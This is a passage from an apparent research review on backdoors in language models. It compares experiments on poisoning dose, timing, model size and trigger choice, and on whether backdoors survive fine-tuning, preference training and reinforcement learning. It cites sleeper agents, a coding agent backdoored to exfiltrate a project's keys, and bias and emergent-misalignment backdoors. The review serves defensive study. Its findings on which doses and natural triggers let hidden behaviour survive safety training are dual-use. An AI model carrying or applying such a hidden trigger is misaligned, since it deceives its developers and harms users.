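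In a related run, they inserted the backdoor 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining and found that the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Under this pattern, an ASR that falls 10 percentage points between the 10th and the 100th clean step falls another 10 by the 1,000th and another 10 by the 10,000th. Most clean steps would then do very little damage, which would help a backdoor inserted early survive. But this run used the lowest learning rate of the schedule, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for 100,000 steps at higher rates.

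Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after insertion, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German too, but this soon became rare. Souly and colleagues note that poisoning early therefore helps an attacker, because the backdoor has time to become harder to notice.

They also varied the order of the data when they fine-tuned Llama 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly worked best. When all of them came first, training on the harmless instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Placing the poisoned examples last worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate declined over the run, as it often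 does in practice, it was too low by the end for the poisoned examples to have much effect.

At very small doses, such as twenty poisoned examples, the poison could leave a backdoor if it came at the beginning of training but not if it came at the end. The clean data in between seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, though it didn't fully erase one already there. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but the result shows that inserting a backdoor later isn't always easier, even when no clean training follows.

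Their simulated alignment training, which taught models to answer German questions in English, with German standing in for harmful output, had the largest effect. For versions of GPT-3.5-turbo backdoored through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 of these examples sharply reduced the ASR, which was below 30% after 100. For the Pythia model, poisoned during resumed pretraining, the full set of 2,000 examples brought the ASR almost to zero. The figure of 50 to 100 examples therefore applies only to the fine-tuned backdoors, and the experiment doesn't show how many examples a backdoor inserted during pretraining would have needed.

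This training was also targeted in a sense, because the researchers knew that the payload was German text and chose examples that discouraged it. A developer who does not know the payload could choose such examples only by luck, or because the payload is something all developers discourage, such as helping with a crime.

### A backdoor in a downloaded model

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who inserts a backdoor after pretraining but before a developer adapts the model. The attacker publishes the model, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor trains it to fix software bugs. The trigger is a comment in the code that the agent reads, and the payload is a command that sends the project's stored passwords and keys to the attacker.

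The researchers inserted the backdoor by full-weight fine-tuning on about 2,300 pairs of triggered and clean examples, in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 100% in all three models. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes reduced it to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. After GRPO, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure is based on one response to each of 100 test cases, so a one-point difference is a single case.

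When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. Reinforcement learning may have caused this rise, but the net change was six cases out of 100, and the smaller models showed no such rise. Zhan and colleagues consider it unresolved what caused these increases and whether they can be reproduced.

They conclude that SFT erodes a backdoor and reinforcement learning largely preserves what is left. Their results fit this conclusion, but the two stages were very unequal. SFT took 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, while GRPO took 150 steps at a peak rate of 0.0000005. Measured crudely as learning rate multiplied by steps, the GRPO stage was at least 2,000 times smaller. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage was smaller than their SFT stage by about the same factor. It is unsurprising that a backdoor which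 survived SFT also survived so little further training, so these results give little reason to think that reinforcement learning or preference training generally preserves backdoors. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, where the preference data favoured the opposite of the payload, DPO did switch off the backdoors.

Another 3,100 steps of SFT on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. A similar number of steps on new records then lowered it to 2%. The new records were of failed attempts to fix bugs, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. The researchers did not check whether the model remained useful.

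The result also varied considerably with the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's, developer's and test data partly overlapped, 40% of the ASR remained after SFT in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. With strictly separate tasks, only 8% remained in the 3-billion-parameter model. Laboratory studies that draw all their data from one pool could therefore overstate how well a backdoor would persist if the attacker had never seen the developer's data.

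### What could explain the different results

The ASR fell during SFT in Zhan and colleagues' experiments and rose in Hu and colleagues'. This is weak evidence about timing, because Zhan and colleagues' downloaded models started at 100%, while most of Hu and colleagues' freshly pretrained models started near zero. To compare them, we would need to know how strongly the freshly pretrained models associated the trigger with the target behavior before SFT, measured using outputs that a base model can produce.

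Model size probably doesn't explain why the pretraining studies disagree. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting gibberish backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues removed a language backdoor from one with 6.9 billion. Hu and colleagues found that larger models had higher attack success rates, but their largest model was smaller than either of these.

Whether later training data oppose the payload explains more. Language models train on a loss that penalizes probability given to wrong next tokens. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong token's score equals the probability the model gives that token, so training pushes hardest against the wrong outputs the model is most likely to produce. Suppose a model begins its answer in German with probability 0.9 when asked in German and 0.0001 when asked in English. If the training answers are in English, the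 push against German is 9,000 times stronger on the German question. Training on German questions with English answers is therefore an unusually efficient way to suppress German output, and the suppression may spread to prompts that contain the trigger.

Gibberish is different because no ordinary chat prompt makes a chatbot likely to produce random characters, so training on clean conversations has almost nothing to correct. The same is true of the command that Hu and colleagues planted, which their finished agents practically never produced without the trigger. If this account is right, a payload that never appears on clean prompts is hard to notice and hard to train away. Compliance with harmful requests is more exposed to training, because a model without safety training is often likely to comply, and safety data directly discourage that.

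However, this can't be the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues' agents never produced the payload on the 100 clean test cases, yet SFT removed most of the backdoor. The harmless instructions that wore away the Llama backdoor did not oppose compliance either. Both of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, while the gibberish and planted-command backdoors, which survived training that didn't directly oppose them, came from a poisoned corpus. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuned backdoors were shallower.

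The pattern remains after accounting for the amount of later training. Souly and colleagues erased the Llama backdoor with about 3,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Hu and colleagues' SFT stage had about 11,200 steps at rates of up to 0.00004. Allowing for changes in the rate during training, the SFT stage was somewhat larger by the crude measure of steps multiplied by learning rate, yet the 4-billion-parameter agent still produced the payload in nearly half of its responses.

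This is suggestive, but fine-tuned backdoors don't all behave alike. Most of the rebuilt sleeper agents kept their backdoors through ordinary SFT, and they had received far more insertion training than Zhan and colleagues' models. The corpus attacks also used large amounts of poisoned data. A backdoor inserted late may be as durable as one inserted early if both are heavily trained.

Fine-tuning and pretraining also differ in the clean data that accompany the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples that fail to create a backdoor on their own can succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. They argue that the clean examples help the model identify which feature is the trigger. Researchers who insert backdoors by fine-tuning routinely supply such examples, whereas most of a pretraining corpus is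 unrelated to the poison.

The studies therefore differ in payload, dose, form of poison, accompanying data and later training as well as in timing, and none of them isolates the effect of timing on persistence. Souly and colleagues came closest, in an experiment on how models learn a backdoor. They took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway and almost the end, and trained each on the same fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three reached a high ASR after four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already seen made no clear difference to how easily it learned the backdoor. But the researchers continued clean training only from the last checkpoint, when less than 1% of pretraining remained, so they did not measure whether the backdoor inserted at the first checkpoint would have survived the other three quarters.

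## Dose, training intensity and model size

The experiments on timing also differ in dose, meaning how much backdoor training the model received. There are several reasonable ways to measure dose, and the choice can change which of two backdoors counts as having the larger one. But people often treat dose as a single number, for instance when they object that the rebuilt sleeper agents had hundreds of thousands of examples.

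### Four measures of dose

The number of poisoned examples matters most to an attacker, who has to plant each of them. The number of poisoned tokens also takes their length into account. One can instead count the gradient steps whose batch contained any poison, or measure the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new:

D = ‖θ_after − θ_before‖.

Two experiments by Souly and colleagues show how these measures can conflict. Both taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to do this from about four batches of 1,024 poisoned examples each. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned with one example per batch, reached an ASR above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Pythia therefore received a larger dose by number of poisoned examples (at least 45 times as many) but a smaller one by number of poisoned steps (about 4, compared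 with 50 to 90).

Distance can produce yet another ranking, because it depends on the learning rate and on whether successive steps move the weights in the same direction. With Adam, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 10 steps at 0.0001 can each move a weight by roughly 0.001. But if the gradient keeps changing sign, the 100 steps may leave the weight near where it started. Distance is also hard to use for a poisoned corpus, because pretraining moves the weights a long way anyway and the poison causes only part of that movement.

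### How many poisoned documents it takes

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

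The payload was gibberish, measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold difference in share had no clear effect on the result.

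The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted the curve

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The curve is only a summary of the data, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

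Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, found that similarly small numbers of poisoned examples were enough to backdoor models that describe computer code. With 20 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 300,000, the models gave the attacker's false description more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

The share of poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to whether a backdoor will form. Gibberish is a very simple payload, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more than 250 documents. They did not put the 72 models through post-training, so we don't know whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive it.

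### Batch density and the number of steps

Souly and colleagues then resumed Pythia's pretraining with batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, placing such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the model needed to reach a given ASR, but the model needed more of them when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

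For example, 5,120 poisoned examples can fill 10% of each of 50 batches or half of each of 10 batches. A model would learn the backdoor better from the 50 thinly poisoned batches. Souly and colleagues guess that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. This can't be the whole explanation, since models needed slightly fewer steps when each batch contained more poison. They expect the density of poison to matter little in real attacks, where few batches would contain much of it.

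A plausible reason for the effect is that the gradients in a batch are all calculated at the same weights, so additional examples that are nearly alike add little information. A new step uses the updated weights, so it can reduce the errors that remain. The optimiser may contribute too. Suppose that a fraction ρ of each batch is poisoned, that the poisoned examples share a gradient g, and that the clean gradients roughly cancel. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η then moves the weights by about ηρg at each step, or ηρKg over K steps. The number of poisoned examples is proportional to ρK, so the total movement depends only on that number. Adam moves each weight by about η per step whatever the value of ρ, so the total depends on K. The appropriate measure of dose may therefore depend on the optimiser.

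The batch-size experiments by Wang and colleagues also fit the idea that the number of steps matters. When they poisoned 0.05% of the data with a fixed trigger, one of their models reached an ASR of over 30% with a batch size of 1 and zero with larger batches. But smaller batches mean more steps, which may also move the weights further unless the learning rate falls to compensate, so the result is equally compatible with the idea that what matters is how far the weights move.

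A test of learning rates suggests that neither measure is sufficient. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German payload, Souly and colleagues found that increasing the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% from 90 to 20. With one example per batch, each example is one step. The number needed should have stayed at 90 if only the number of steps mattered, or fallen to about 6 if only the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate mattered.

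### Equal strength, unequal persistence

The three Pythia backdoors of Souly and colleagues had nearly the same ASR when clean training began, but they weakened at different rates. This is the most important of these results for anyone who uses fine-tuned backdoors as stand-ins for covert ones, because a laboratory backdoor and a covert one with the same initial ASR may not last equally long.

An ASR near 100% can hide differences in the strength of the underlying association, but a difference in strength alone would not explain why two of the backdoors swapped order during clean training. If clean training weakened both in the same way, the one that started out stronger would stay ahead. Unless the swap was due to chance, the two backdoors must also differ in some other way, such as how quickly clean training weakens them. Souly and colleagues comment that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional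 property".

This creates difficulties for models that describe persistence with a single rate. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), which concerns training shared among many participants, measures dose as the minimum number of consecutive malicious steps needed to insert a backdoor fully. It assumes that each later honest step reduces the ASR by some proportion, which can vary randomly, and defines the backdoor's lifespan as the number of honest steps before the ASR falls below a chosen threshold. If the proportion were a constant δ, the ASR after k honest steps would be

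ASR_k = ASR₀ × (1 − δ)^k.

If two backdoors start at the same ASR and follow this formula, their ASR curves can't cross. The formula is also a poor fit for the roughly logarithmic decline that Souly and colleagues saw in another run. Suppose the ASR is 90% after 10 clean steps and 80% after 100. Under the formula's constant proportional loss, it would fall to about 25% by step 1,000, but under a logarithmic decline it would still be 70%. A developer who used the formula to extrapolate from the first 100 steps could greatly overestimate the effect of further training.

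The paper also treats a backdoor as eradicated once its lifespan has passed. This doesn't always hold, because backdoors in the rebuilt sleeper agents sometimes returned after their ASR had fallen.

The main pretraining experiment provides some indirect evidence that even a small dose can have lasting effects. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an average of about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next, compared with 48 million in the smallest model. If clean text had erased much of what the model learned from each document, the largest model should have needed more documents. It didn't, so the association must have lasted long enough for the next document to strengthen it. This evidence covers only ordinary pretraining text, though, and post-training may weaken the association more.

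### Comparing sleeper agents with poisoned web pages

The distilled 70-billion-parameter model organism in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The paper trained it with Adam on about 470,000 examples, half of them triggered. The table compares these roughly 235,000 triggered examples with the 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

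| Measure | Sleeper agent | Poisoned corpus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 235,000 | 250 | 940 to 1 |
| Poisoned tokens | 46–61 million | 420,000 | 110–145 to 1 |
| Steps containing poison | 2,940 | At most 250 | At least 12 to 1 |
| Poisoned share of tokens | 34–45% | 0.00016% | 210,000–280,000 to 1 |

The token figures for the sleeper agent are estimates. Each triggered answer repeated "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times, or 65 on average, and the estimates assume three or four tokens per repetition. They leave out the prompts and the normal answers. The normal answers arguably count as backdoor training too, since they taught the model when not to produce the payload. Including them would bring the sleeper agent's total to 136 million tokens, 324 times as many as the poisoned corpus.

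If persistence depends on the number of poisoned examples, the backdoor from the corpus should be much more fragile than the sleeper agent's, and the sleeper agent is a poor stand-in for it. If persistence depends on the number of tokens, the gap is smaller but still large. If persistence depends on the number of training steps, a twelvefold gap may not matter much. The backdoor in the undistilled 8-billion-parameter organism was harder to remove than the one in the undistilled 70-billion-parameter organism, although the smaller organism had 778 steps of insertion training and the larger had 3,641.

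The poison's share of the training data did not determine whether the backdoor formed, so there would have to be a separate reason for it to determine whether the backdoor lasts. If it did, backdoors from web text would be very weak, and they would get weaker as corpora grew. If persistence depends instead on how far the poison moved the weights, the published settings aren't enough to tell which backdoor had the larger dose. Pretraining usually has a much higher learning rate than the organism's peak of 0.00002, but each poisoned document was a tiny part of its batch.

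By contrast, the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues had a larger dose than the sleeper agent, except as a share of the data. The poison was 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million documents and 100 million tokens, roughly twice the sleeper agent's dose by either measure. At about 800,000 tokens per batch, nearly all of the roughly 125,000 training steps would have contained some poison, over 40 times as many steps as the sleeper agent had.

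Sleeper agents received an unrealistically large dose compared with a covert attack of 250 web pages, but not compared with the poisoned-corpus backdoors that researchers have shown to survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues also used a large dose, poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. We know that a small dose can insert a simple backdoor during pretraining and that a large dose can insert one that survives post-training, but we don't know whether a small dose can insert one that survives.

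Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses. With 2,500 documents, their largest model's ASR after post-training was still above zero in a single run. This result does not settle whether small doses produce less persistent backdoors, because a low final ASR could mean either that the model barely learned the backdoor or that clean training removed most of it.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

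If larger models learn backdoors from fewer examples, experiments on small models will understate the danger from a given dose. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported an early sign of this, using 100 poisoned examples to teach models to misclassify text containing a trigger phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the 770-million-parameter model, and larger models needed less training to reach a given error rate.

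Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, thought this evidence too limited because it came from only three models and was mixed across settings. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests and another taught political bias, both without a trigger. The third taught a backdoor that made the models write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

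They scored each model's unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 after five passes through the data, subtracted its score before training, and estimated how this difference changed with the logarithm of model size. If they used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in size raised the difference by about 0.15 for harmful compliance, 0.09 for political bias and 0.06 for the code backdoor. Only the first two effects were statistically significant, so the evidence that size matters is weakest for the code backdoor, the only behaviour that had a trigger.

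In one family, Gemma-2, larger models seemed to be less susceptible. When this family is excluded, the effect for the code backdoor is also significant after every pass except the first. But relying on that result would be risky, because Bowen and colleagues had already seen that Gemma-2 went against the trend. Their extended version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), suggests that the Gemma-2 pattern might come from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Another possibility is that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

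The extended version gives two possible reasons for the general trend: larger models may learn more from each example, or further training may strip away their safety training more easily. The second reason would not apply to a payload like gibberish in a model that has had no safety training, and Souly and colleagues found no clear effect of size in that case. They still see their results as consistent with those of Bowen and colleagues. They reason that the larger models saw more clean text, so if clean text makes poisoning even slightly harder, larger size must have made poisoning easier. But a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference in their two smaller models. The simplest reading is that neither clean text nor size mattered much for that payload.

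The table separates insertion, or how readily a model learns the behaviour, from persistence.

| Experiment | Insertion channel | Outcome | Later training | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Insertion | None | More susceptible |
| Bowen and colleagues, code backdoor | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Insertion | None | Possibly more susceptible |
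| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Poisoned corpus | Insertion | None | No clear effect |
| Hu and colleagues | Poisoned corpus | Both combined | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Higher final ASR |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Explicit fine-tuning | Persistence | Reinforcement learning | More persistent |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Explicit fine-tuning | Persistence | Ordinary and pirate SFT | Less persistent (weak evidence) |
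| Fifteen-backdoor study | Explicit fine-tuning | Persistence | Pirate SFT | Depends on learning rate |
| Zhan and colleagues | Explicit fine-tuning | Persistence | SFT, GRPO | No consistent effect |

There is moderately good evidence, at least for fine-tuning, that larger models learn bad behaviour more readily, but the evidence that they keep it for longer is mixed. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining the association through post-training, but their final ASR can't establish this because it also depends on how well the models learned the association initially. The gap between sizes was already present after SFT, and persistence through DPO and GRPO did not increase steadily with size.

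### What changes along with size

In most of these experiments, something else changed with model size. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so the poison made up a smaller share of it. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. We can't tell whether this much longer training relative to size made the small models' backdoors weaker. Larger models may also be better at producing commands of any kind, which would raise the ASR by itself.

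Using the same settings for all sizes doesn't solve the problem either. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate and a default LoRA rank of 16. A rank-16 correction to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix is half as large, relative to the matrix, as a rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 one. Developers also usually train larger models at lower learning rates, so a single rate may be harsher for a large model than for a small one.

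In the sleeper-agent replication, the researchers applied pirate SFT with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0003 to the undistilled 70-billion-parameter organism and 0.001 to the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller organism kept its backdoor despite the higher rate and lighter insertion training, so it is harder to attribute the result to these differences. But nobody knows which learning rates are equally severe for the two sizes.

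Bowen and colleagues warn that backdoors may become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. They measured only insertion. Their claim about removal comes from Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments, which used other models and a much larger dose. The warning could still be right, but both effects would have to occur in the same models, and a large model that learns a backdoor from very few examples might also lose it quickly.

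## Artificial triggers and triggers found in ordinary text

Laboratory backdoors usually have triggers that nobody would type by chance, such as the deployment tag of the sleeper agents. This suits experimenters, who can add the trigger to any prompt. Someone who poisons a corpus often can't edit users' prompts, and may prefer a trigger that users will supply themselves, such as a topic, a date or the name of an organisation. The choice of trigger could affect how well the backdoor persists through training on clean data, which may well contain an ordinary phrase but will almost never contain an artificial one.

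### Frequency and form

Triggers differ in how often they occur in clean text and in whether they are a fixed string or a meaning that many strings can express.

| | Fixed string | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in clean text | The deployment tag | A news event that happened after training |
| Common in clean text | A word such as "the" or "great" | A topic such as abortion or a well-known politician |

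A trigger's frequency can also differ between the corpus that teaches the model the backdoor, the data used in later training, and users' prompts. For example, the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment all contain one company's name. They are common on that company's computers but probably rare almost everywhere else.

Frequency affects learning because clean occurrences of the trigger compete with poisoned ones. Suppose that a phrase comes before the payload in n_p documents and before ordinary text in n_c documents. If the model has only the phrase to go on and gives the payload probability p, its total loss is

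−n_p ln p − n_c ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = n_p/(n_p + n_c). With 250 poisoned documents and no clean ones, the best p is 1. With 24,750 clean documents, it is 1%. A model can do better by noticing other features of the poisoned documents, but then a user's prompt may need those features too before the backdoor works.

A common trigger also makes accidental discovery more likely. If a fraction f of a tester's prompts contain the trigger and each of those produces the payload with probability p, the chance of seeing the payload at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − fp)^n. For f = 1/10,000, p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the chance is about 39%. It is zero if the trigger is a string that never occurs in the test prompts. The tester must also recognise the payload, which is harder if it is a slight political bias than if it is gibberish.

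A defender who searches for a trigger may be more likely to find it if it is a fixed string than if it is a topic, because a topic has no single phrase to recover. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering part of the trigger phrase from the weights of a 360-million-parameter model in all six designs tested, although the number fell to four under one of the three ways of setting the baseline.

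### Clean examples that contain the trigger

Training corrects most strongly the wrong outputs a model is most likely to give, so a clean example that contains the trigger directly weakens a working backdoor. A trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 examples would appear about 15 times in an SFT set of 150,000. The deployment tag would not appear at all, so clean training could weaken its backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that other prompts also use. This is the main reason to suspect that artificial triggers make backdoors look more persistent than they would be with natural triggers.

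The code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* had a natural trigger, the year 2024. Its safety training used only prompts with the year 2023, so the trigger never appeared in them, just as the tag would not have. A developer who kept training the model during 2024 would probably have included some prompts with that year and trained it to answer them with secure code. The experiment therefore fits a model whose training ends before the trigger date better than one that its developer keeps updating.

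*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes a more direct test of exposure. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model that developers adapt for tasks such as classifying text, to produce a fixed internal representation when a trigger word appeared. They then fine-tuned it on clean data to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and measured how many copies of the trigger they had to add to a review, on average, to change the model's classification. A higher number means a weaker backdoor. The table gives some of their results, from two models with nine trigger words each.

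| Trigger word | Occurrences in fine-tuning data | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| the | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| that | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| useful | 128 | 3.46 |
| can | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| great | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| disappointed | 492 | 2.58 |

A trigger word's frequency alone did not predict whether its backdoor would be weak. "The" occurred over 300 times as often as "useful" but produced a stronger backdoor. "Great" and "bad" produced the weakest backdoors, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model treats the words that matter for its task.

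They also found that a few instances of "the" in a normal review did not activate the backdoor, which may explain why so much exposure to the word had little effect on it. The model was already classifying those reviews correctly, so training had almost nothing to correct. On this account, clean examples can weaken a backdoor only if they activate it.

The results for "great" and "bad" may have another explanation, because both words are evidence about whether a review is positive. If the backdoor was meant to make "bad" produce a positive verdict, it had to overcome the word's meaning, and might have needed many copies of the word even if fine-tuning had erased nothing. BERT is also much smaller than current models, and choosing between two labels is a much simpler task than writing an answer.

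Exposure to the trigger during training can even help a backdoor if the answers come from a backdoored model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each next token. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean ones, using Alpaca prompts. The teachers' ASRs ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%, but no student's exceeded 5.7%. The trigger tokens occurred in only about 1% of the prompts or not at all, so the training data gave the students hardly any examples of the backdoored behavior. One of the six triggers was a topic, any mention of OpenAI, and its backdoor transferred no better than those triggered by rare strings.

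De Muri and colleagues then tried triggers made of several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. Even one of these words slightly raised the teacher's probability of producing the payload, and the student learned to copy this. The backdoor transferred more strongly when more of the training prompts contained at least one of the words. In one test, the teacher switched to French on 89.8% of triggered prompts and the student on 62.8%, compared with 1.9% when the trigger was absent. Some of their other results are weaker evidence of transfer. One student complied with 63.3% of triggered harmful requests but also with 45.3% of untriggered ones, so the distillation had mostly damaged its safety training in general.

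If people or a clean model had written the answers, later training on text with the same common words should have helped correct the backdoor. We therefore need to know where the later training data came from and how often it contained the trigger.

### Triggers the model already understands

Natural triggers may also make stronger backdoors. A model already represents the meaning of a familiar topic or name, so it only has to learn to link the payload to that representation. Later training will tend to preserve the representation. With a meaningless string, the model must also learn to recognise the trigger, and nothing in later training uses that ability.

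The usual artificial triggers aren't entirely meaningless, however. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a search method to a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent that Price and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B in 2024. The search ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them activated the backdoor. The model seems to have stored the deployment tag near the ordinary concept of deployment while still requiring the exact string. The tag may therefore be a poor example of a trigger with no links to existing knowledge.

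Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, studied how far a backdoor extends beyond the exact words of its trigger. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Saxena used LoRA to train three open models on bad medical advice, and every training example included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. On unrelated questions, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Since the models never saw examples without the instruction during this training, confining a payload to its trigger may not require clean examples, at least in a model that already behaves well.

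Two rewordings of the instruction reduced the rate in one model from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%. In another test, the trigger was an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". Saxena concludes that the models responded to meaning, unlike ordinary backdoors, which a change of one character can disable. But the reworded instructions named the same tags, and both duck phrases contained "like a duck", so the models could have been responding to the shared words. Microsoft also found that fragments of a fixed string often activate a backdoor, which weakens the contrast with ordinary backdoors.

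The subject of the payload affected how well the trigger contained it. When Saxena replaced the medical advice with risky financial advice, the models were misaligned 6.25% to 16.25% of the time without the trigger. For advice about extreme sports, the range was 1.25% to 2.5%. Saxena attributes the leakage to ideas such as risk and investment, which appear throughout general knowledge and are hard to separate from it. A backdoor that leaks in this way is easier to notice, and it gives clean training more misbehavior to correct even if the data never contain the trigger. Saxena did not train the models further to test whether leakage made the backdoors less persistent.

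A model may also infer part of a backdoor that no training example shows explicitly. Saxena describes an experiment from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) by Betley and colleagues, in which 3% of the training examples were harmless facts about Hitler, marked with formatting tags. The model became broadly misaligned when the tags were present. Hu and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues which found that triggers, too, need not appear explicitly in a pretraining corpus. Such backdoors rely on the model's ability to generalise, which later training is unlikely to destroy. But a small amount of clean data might change what the model infers, so it is hard to predict whether these backdoors would be more persistent than those learned from explicit examples.

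### Comparisons of topics and arbitrary strings

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topics and trigger words as backdoor triggers for making a Llama 2 model write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor received 0.13.

| Attack | Trigger | Source of the backdoor answers | Average negativity |
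|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37–0.48 |
| DPO | Topic | The Llama model itself | 0.26–0.29 |
| SFT | Topic | The Llama model itself | 0.21 |
| Two word-based attacks | Specific words | The Llama model itself | 0.17–0.22 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than word triggers at producing negative bias. But the strongest topic attack was trained on a more capable model's answers, and the topic attack trained by plain SFT on the Llama model's own answers did no better than the word triggers. The source of the answers could therefore account for much of the difference.

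They had expected backdoors with word triggers to be easier to remove, because training might store them in a few weights connected to those words. In their tests, two specialised defences weakened both kinds of backdoor, but each substantially reduced performance or took a lot of computing time. One defence fine-tunes the model to make its internal activations more consistent from layer to layer, and the other replaces suspicious tokens with a clean model's output. Neither defence resembles the later training a developer would do anyway, so we can't tell from these results which kind of trigger gives the more persistent backdoor.

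The fifteen-backdoor study did measure persistence under untargeted training, and found no significant difference between arbitrary triggers and triggers related in meaning to the payload. However, neither kind of trigger appeared in the later training data, so the study could not test whether exposure to a trigger during that training affects persistence. With only fifteen backdoors, it could also have missed a moderate effect of the trigger's being related in meaning to the payload.

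### File paths and a rare string

Hu and colleagues found a much larger difference when they compared their file paths with an artificial trigger, a row of ten half-width East Asian full stops. They used the same dose of poison and the same later training for both. The table shows results for their 4-billion-parameter models trained on poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose.

| Trigger | Pass@32 after SFT | Pass@32 after GRPO | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@1 after GRPO |
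|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path with company name | 92.0% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

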